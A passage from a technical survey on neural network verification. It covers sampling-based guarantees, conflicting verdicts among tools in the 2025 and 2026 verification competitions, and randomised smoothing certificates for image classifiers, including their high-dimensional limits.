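On Cityscapes, Hashemi and colleagues compared the plain box with two methods based on randomised smoothing. The box left less than 0.08% of pixels undecided, while the smoothing methods left between 5% and 39%. The comparison favours the box because its guarantee covers only random inputs within the radius, whereas smoothing's covers every input, though for a modified network. The largest L2 radius was 0.82. Spread over 6.3 million values, random noise of that length changes each by about a twelfth of one brightness step, which would affect the output of few networks. For future work, Hashemi and colleagues suggest a variant of conformal prediction that tolerates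 some error in the assumed distribution.

### SAVER's sample bounds

*SAVER*, a toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), checks whether the output falls inside a user-chosen set often enough. It scores each output by its signed distance to the set's edge, which is negative inside and positive outside. If too many outputs fall outside, SAVER moves the edge outwards by a single distance θ. If a smaller set would still contain enough outputs, θ is negative and the set shrinks.

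SAVER offers two ways to choose the number of samples. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error in the whole distribution of scores. To keep the estimated share below every possible threshold within ε of the truth, with an error chance of β, it needs

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

Scenario optimisation instead looks for the smallest θ that accommodates every sample. For a permitted share Δ of outputs outside the set, it needs

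N ≥ (1/Δ) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/β) + 1).

With ε, Δ and β all equal to 0.001, the first bound (DKW) requires 3,800,452 samples and the second requires 12,510. DKW needs far more because its sample count grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/Δ, and because it gives an estimate at every threshold instead of a limit at one. In fact, 6,905 samples are enough for the same guarantee as the second bound, because the smallest θ that accommodates every sample is the largest score, so the conformal formula with ℓ = m applies.

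Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried both bounds on a small network with four inputs and two outputs. The inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. An exact verifier would have no bounded region to work with. The DKW method shrank a disc of radius 20,000 to a radius of about 767, and the scenario method shrank it to about 16,221.

The DKW disc contained 99.9% of the samples but guarantees only 99.8%, because that estimate could be off by 0.1 percentage points. The scenario disc guarantees 99.9%, but its radius depends on the single most extreme of 12,510 samples. A conformal rank would be a useful compromise, because a tester could discard the two largest of the 12,510 scores and still guarantee 99.9% with more than 99.9% confidence. For such a heavy-tailed distribution, the third-largest score is usually far smaller than the largest.

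### Conflicting verdicts on CIFAR-100

In the 2025 competition, NNV's developers used conformal prediction alongside the tool's sound methods. Kaulen and colleagues note that conformal prediction gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition has no separate verdict for such guarantees.

On CIFAR-100, NNV declared 190 of the 200 questions safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 safe and refuted 29. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, the two tools must have given opposite answers on at least 19 questions. NNV's 190 verdicts almost certainly came from its conformal mode, because a sound method cannot prove a false property, and the strongest exact verifier proved little more than half as many.

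NNV's score depended on which of the contest's two counterexample rules applied. Under the strict rule, it received credit for all 190 answers and got the top score of 100, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 67.9. Under the tolerant rule, which accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶, it received 19 penalties and scored zero.

Because NNV received exactly 19 penalties, the ten questions it left open must all have been among the 29 with counterexamples. It therefore declared the other 19 safe, along with every question that had no known counterexample. Its samples gave some information about which regions contained failures, but not enough to identify most of them.

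Both tools can still be right, because the exact verifier checks every input in the region, while the conformal run only bounds the share of random inputs that pass. Random inputs can easily miss a thin strip of failures that an exact verifier finds, as in the earlier two-input example. If the strip covers 0.01% of the region, a conformal run with 8,000 held-out samples, using the second-largest score, passes the network about 81% of the time. The resulting claim, that at least 99.9% of random inputs pass, is true.

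Such disagreements should be common with 3,072 input dimensions, since random noise seldom points in the directions an attacker would choose. The 19 verdicts were wrong because the task in the contest is to decide whether any counterexample exists, though a counterexample doesn't refute NNV's probabilistic claim.

Penalties reveal this only where another tool finds a counterexample. Under both rules, NNV received credit for 71 proofs on the 72 YOLO questions, ten more than α,β-CROWN. Those verdicts were probably also conformal, and if so, the score table does not distinguish them from proofs.

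### SobolBox and the sentence questions

SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples the input region with a Sobol sequence, which covers a small region more evenly than random draws because each new point falls into a gap left by the earlier ones. In one dimension, the points might be 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the eighths in between. A local optimiser, L-BFGS-B, then starts from the samples with the most extreme outputs and moves step by step towards still more extreme ones without leaving the region. The tool uses the lowest and highest values found as its estimate of the output range, and returns "unsat" if no violation fits within that range.

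SobolBox's estimated range can only err by being too narrow, so a poor search can produce a false proof. CROWN's bounds err by being too wide, which can only cause it to miss a proof. SobolBox also provides no confidence level, because neither its evenly spread points nor its optimiser's steps are independent random draws.

The table shows its 2025 results. The count of "safe" verdicts assumes that every penalty was for a false "safe" verdict, not a faulty counterexample.

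| Questions | Inputs | Counterexamples found, of those known | Declared safe | Penalties, strict | Penalties, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks (TLL) | 2 | 17 of 17 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 43 of 47 | 119 | 1 | 1 |
| Road scenes (cGAN) | 5 | 10 of 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 30 | 215 of 647 | 816 | 21 | 403 |
| 3-SAT puzzles | 2 to 100 | 10 of 50 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

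The search works well with up to five inputs. With 30, halving every input range makes about a billion boxes, and any practical number of samples reaches only a small fraction of them. The local optimiser helps only if one of its starting points lies on a slope that leads to a violation. The puzzles are even harder because their solutions are isolated corners with little around them to guide a search.

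The 21 strict penalties on the sentence questions undercount SobolBox's errors. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for the other 647, so it contradicts at least 383 of SobolBox's 816 "safe" verdicts. A fault in α,β-CROWN is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because PyRAT also found 647 counterexamples and three other verifiers each found between 636 and 645. The tolerant count of 403 is consistent with these figures.

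Under the strict rule, α,β-CROWN received points for all 647 refutations, while SobolBox kept its points for "safe" verdicts on at least 362 of the same questions. It seems that a counterexample that failed the exact check by a tiny amount still earned points for the tool that found it, but did not count against other tools.

The organisers introduced the second rule because of rounding differences between machines, but Kaulen and colleagues don't explain why the sentence questions are so sensitive to them. One likely cause is that attacks tend to end on the boundary of the box, so when a tool saves 30 boundary values as rounded decimals, one can easily land just outside.

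The other benchmarks fit this explanation. A solution to a 3-SAT puzzle consists of zeros and ones, which computers store exactly, and the two rules give the same 33 penalties there. On ACAS Xu, wrong verdicts were rare mainly because SobolBox missed at most four counterexamples, which also left few cases where the two rules could differ.

Results from sound verifiers showed the same kind of contradiction. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN was credited with refuting all 50 questions, while under the strict rule CORA was also credited with proving 18 of them and NeuralSAT with proving 12. The tolerant rule penalized all 30 proofs. The scores alone don't show whether these proofs were false or the counterexamples were valid only with the tolerance.

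### Results under the 2026 rules

Under the revised rules, a borderline counterexample can no longer overturn a proof. The new tool n2v, a Python successor to NNV by the same group, also includes a conformal mode.

| Tool | Declared safe and credited | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |

On CIFAR-100, NNV declared 93 questions safe, down from 190 the year before, and found 12 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 33 questions. These totals no longer imply that the two tools disagreed, and if NNV had again declared nearly everything safe, it would probably have been penalized for some of those 33. It must have used its conformal mode less often or with more cautious settings. Its sound methods also seem to have improved, since its ACAS Xu proofs rose from 71 to 130. n2v found 32 counterexamples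 on CIFAR-100 but declared nothing safe, so there is no sign that its conformal mode produced any verdicts there.

A clean record is slightly weaker evidence under these rules than under the tolerant rule of 2025, because a verifier now avoids a penalty for a false "safe" verdict if the only known counterexample is borderline.

SobolBox received both of its penalties on the road-scene benchmark, where it missed two of the 12 known counterexamples. It also received credit there for nine "safe" verdicts, one more than any sound tool could prove.

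The tool stopped answering most of the sentence questions, which is the main reason they no longer caused it trouble. Of its 204 credited "safe" verdicts, 184 came from four other benchmarks, so at most 20 were about sentences, compared with 816 in 2025. Its developer had added a global search and a further search for counterexamples around each optimum, which may have used up the 20 seconds allowed for each sentence question.

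## Randomised smoothing and its worst-case guarantee

Random samples can easily miss a narrow spike of counterexamples close to the data point. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by changing the classifier. The new, smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network (the base classifier) on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A narrow spike changes too few of these answers to affect the result, so the smoothed classifier has a worst-case guarantee that the base classifier lacks.

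### From votes to a radius

Earlier work had proved such guarantees with smaller radii than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the votes alone can justify. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each input value, and p the probability that the base classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives that label to every input within L2 distance

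R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is 2.33, so R is 1.16. The formula assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can have any size and architecture.

The guarantee follows from the worst case over base classifiers. If an attacker shifts the input x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts too, and the top label may lose votes. Among base classifiers that give this label a share p at x, the one that loses it the most votes assigns it to the points that become rarer after the shift. Shifting a Gaussian cloud makes points ahead of it more common and points behind it rarer, by a factor that depends only on their position along the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with its boundary at right angles to δ. A share of p at x puts that boundary σ × Φ⁻¹(p) ahead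 of x, and the label keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses it.

The argument also shows that the radius is the largest possible. For any longer shift, the linear classifier has the same p at the original point but a different most likely class at the shifted point. The radius does not depend on the input dimension because only the direction of the shift matters.

The two-input network from the earlier sections, with margin 1 − A − B, has its nearest counterexample to (0, 0) at L2 distance 0.5. With two labels and σ = 0.25, the network mislabels about 2.5% of noisy copies, and the radius R is 0.49. With σ = 0.5, the noise also reaches counterexamples further up and down, so the mislabelled share rises to 21% and R falls to 0.40. More noise therefore increases R only if the base classifier still labels enough of the noisy copies correctly.

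### Counting votes and abstaining

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence, using a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

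The second step needs fresh copies because a label chosen for being the most common in one sample tends to be overrepresented there.

If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. The radius is then about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 for σ = 0.5. This is the largest radius any image can get from this many samples, even if the base classifier gives the same label everywhere. The table shows how many samples, all with the same label, are needed for larger radii at the same confidence.

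| Radius | Unanimous samples |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

The numbers grow so fast because a normal variable is rarely far from its mean. Certifying a radius of 4σ requires showing that fewer than one in 32,000 copies fail, and 5σ requires fewer than one in 3.5 million. Extra samples help even less when the votes are not unanimous. If 1% of copies disagree, going from 10,000 to 100,000 samples increases the radius only from 2.2σ to 2.3σ.

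The 99.9% confidence refers to the random draw of noise. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning an invalid radius. If the radius is valid, the label holds for every input within it, including any that an attacker chooses. Among 500 certified images, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. The certificate applies only to the vote, so the deployed system has to use the vote too. The base classifier on its own may have a counterexample arbitrarily close to x.

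Deployment needs fewer samples than certification because it requires only the top label, not a radius. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the top label's lead could be due to chance. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays within the radius can't make another label win, but may reduce the lead so far that the procedure abstains. A system that uses smoothing therefore needs a safe way to handle abstentions.

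### ImageNet results since 2019

An ordinary network does badly on noisy images because it was not trained on them, so Cohen and colleagues (2019) trained their base classifier on images with added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoising network, trained for this purpose, in front of an existing classifier. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 33%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues' method.

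Better denoisers reversed that result. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise of every strength. They chose the step of its noise schedule that matches σ and used the model to estimate the clean image in a single pass. The usual generation process, with hundreds of small steps, gave sharper images but tended to add details from another class. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needed further training.

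Even a single denoising pass can produce an image that no longer belongs to its original class. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify such images and leaves them out of further training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead search for noise that makes the denoised image especially misleading and train the classifier on the results. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, drop the separate denoiser and train one network to produce similar representations of clean and noisy versions of an image, so each vote takes a single, much faster run.

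The table shows certified accuracy at four L2 radii, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets where the source gives it for that radius. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Samples | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) | 100,000 | 110 s |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71% (83%) | 54% (77%) | 29.5% (60%) | 13% (60%) | 10,000 | about 230 s |
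| Lei and colleagues, larger network | 64% | 51% | 33% | – | 100,000 | 101 s |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) | 10,000 | – |

(Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for radius 2, but 100,000 samples can't certify more than 1.9 at that level. The entry probably belongs to σ = 1, which has the ordinary accuracy of 44% that Carlini and colleagues report for it.)

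The last row has the highest figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images. Their result of 74 out of 100 has a 95% interval from 64% to 82%, which includes the 71% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The gain at radius 3 is larger and harder to attribute to chance. The number of samples also limits this gain. With σ = 1, an image can be certified at that radius only if at most three of 10,000 copies disagree, whereas about 100 could disagree if 100,000 copies were used.

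The time for the diffusion method comes from Lei and colleagues, who reran it with a smaller classifier. Their rerun certified 61% of images at radius 0.5, ten percentage points fewer than the original experiment. Their own network certifies more images than the rerun at every radius, but not more than the original experiment at radius 0.5 or 1.0. Its clearest advantage is speed. A smaller version of it took 6 seconds for 10,000 samples and certified 62.6% of images at radius 0.5. Using 100,000 samples raised this to only 63.0%.

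All these methods require σ to be fixed in advance, and a larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. In the results of Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 gave 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but none at 1.0, because 10,000 samples limit the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.8. With σ = 1, the method reached radius 3, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 50%.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image. The radius formula remains valid only where σ is constant, because an attacker could otherwise change the noise level as well as the votes. The method therefore uses a second smoothed classifier to pick σ, certifies that choice too, and keeps the smaller of the two radii. The two certificates' chances of error add up. On CIFAR-10, this took 23 seconds per image instead of 14. On ImageNet, it certified more images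 than an earlier adaptive method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. However, the paper's table shows that a fixed σ of 0.5, with an existing classifier, certified even more at all three (64%, 52% and 35%, against 61%, 48% and 34%).

### Reducing the number of samples

Certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Much of that sampling is unnecessary if the user only wants to know whether the radius reaches a fixed value. For a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p has to exceed 0.84, and 40 unanimous votes are enough. An image close to the threshold needs far more. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences to decide when to stop sampling. These bounds stay valid however often the tester checks them.

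Other methods replace most of the samples with a calculation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. *RRISE* uses a surrogate to estimate the radius of new images, so that each doesn't need thousands of runs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces the work to a single run, but its guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs. This is weaker than the original guarantee, because the errors may be concentrated on the images an attacker would choose.

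### The L∞ radius in high dimensions

The radius formula doesn't contain the input dimension d, but it gives an L2 radius. An L2 neighbourhood of radius R contains an L∞ neighbourhood of radius R/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, an L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.33/255, a third of one brightness step. In the usual format with 256 brightness levels, that L∞ neighbourhood contains no other picture. The L2 guarantee still covers a change of one step to any 16,000 of the 150,528 values, or a change of nearly half the brightness range to any one of them.

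Certifying a useful L∞ radius, such as 8/255, would take a lot of noise because the L2 neighbourhood has to reach the corners of the L∞ one. Even if 100,000 votes were unanimous, σ would have to be at least 0.46 for a CIFAR image and 3.2 for an ImageNet photograph, which is more than three times the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. If a 56 by 56 image is enlarged to 224 by 224, averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. The enlarged image can therefore tolerate four times the noise, which makes its L2 radius four times as large. Since √d is also four times as large, the L∞ radius stays the same. This works only because the extra pixels repeat what the small image already contained. If they added details that the classifier uses, averaging would remove those too.

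Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Three papers from February 2020 show that for L∞ no other noise removes the problem, at least for certificates of this kind.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise that gives every possible base classifier an L∞ radius of ε. On 99% of the input values, the mean square of this noise has to be at least of order

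d × ε² × (1 − δ)/δ²,

where δ is the gap between the two highest scores. For a fixed gap, the typical size of the noise therefore grows in proportion to ε√d. Since brightness has a fixed range, the noise eventually drowns the image.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each input value. For a broad class of such distributions, the largest certifiable L∞ radius falls with input dimension d at least as fast as 1/√d, the rate for Gaussian noise. With uniform noise in a box, it falls as 1/d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves the same 1/√d limit for any method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. The proof covers two labels, and the paper leaves open whether an equally strong limit applies to more.

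### Attempts to get past the limit

These theorems have to allow for the worst base classifier consistent with the votes. For L∞, one bad case is the linear classifier described earlier, which responds only to overall brightness. A real image classifier may behave much better, but p alone doesn't show this. A method that gathers more information about the base classifier can therefore certify a larger radius without contradicting the theorems.

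*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one such method, double sampling, which also uses votes under a second noise distribution. These votes rule out some of the bad base classifiers that would be consistent with the first set. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the classifier's outputs can change.

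The other approach in the 2023 survey reduces the dimension before adding the noise. Suppose a classifier first averages an ImageNet photograph over 4 by 4 blocks, leaving 9,408 values. An L∞ change of r to the photograph changes each average by at most r, so an L2 radius of 0.5 for the averages guarantees an L∞ radius of 1.3/255 for the photograph, four times as large as without averaging. However, averaging removes fine detail from the classifier's input.

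*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives each input value its own noise level, so that pixels that matter little to the classification can take more noise. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid, wide along those pixels and narrow along the others. This helps if the attacker mainly changes unimportant pixels, but an L∞ attacker can change every pixel at once.

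*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a dimension barrier for L2 as well. It cites a bound under which the radius is at most 5/√d times the length that the noise stays below with probability roughly p. For Gaussian noise that length is close to σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ in every dimension. The bound shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows.

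### Comparison with deterministic proofs

Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing on CIFAR-10, under L2 distance, with a deterministic method that bounds the network's outputs through a relaxation. With the same small architecture, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. With a larger network, which the other method couldn't handle, smoothing certified more at every radius. They attribute part of this advantage to the other method's training, which limits the network so severely that many of its filters become zero.

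Deterministic methods have since improved. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks from operations that never increase the L2 distance between two inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, and a single run gives a certified radius without sampling. Their largest ImageNet network, with two billion parameters, certifies 22% of images at radius 1 and has an ordinary accuracy of 41%. With smoothing, Carlini and colleagues certified 54% at the same radius, with an ordinary accuracy of 77%. On CIFAR-10, the best LipNeXt network certified 56% at radius 0.42, while smoothing certified 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5. Smoothing benefited from a classifier pre-trained on a much larger set of images, although Hu and colleagues also added generated images to their CIFAR-10 training data.

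Exact verifiers mostly work with L∞, so comparing them with smoothing requires converting between norms. In the runs described in the first section, α,β-CROWN proved robustness at L∞ radius 2/255 for 66% of CIFAR-10 test images, on a network with 84% ordinary accuracy. An L2 ball of radius 0.43 covers that neighbourhood, so the 65.5% of images that Carlini and colleagues certified at L2 radius 0.5 are also certified at L∞ radius 2/255. Their classifier had 91% ordinary accuracy. At the speed they report, the 100,000 samples for each certificate take about two minutes. Smoothing roughly matches exact verification in this L∞ comparison, although each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error and the classifier had the advantage of extra training data.

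The conversion is impractical at an L∞ radius of 8/255 because it requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and Sun and colleagues certify only 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75. On ImageNet, even an L∞ radius of 1/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.52, slightly more than the 1.5 at which Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56 of their 100 images.

Each of these comparisons involves two different classifiers. An exact verifier analyses a network that answers in one run, while smoothing certifies a vote that takes hundreds or thousands of runs per prediction. Verifying the vote exactly would require tracking the base classifier's answers over the whole Gaussian distribution as its centre moves, which is far harder than checking one small neighbourhood.
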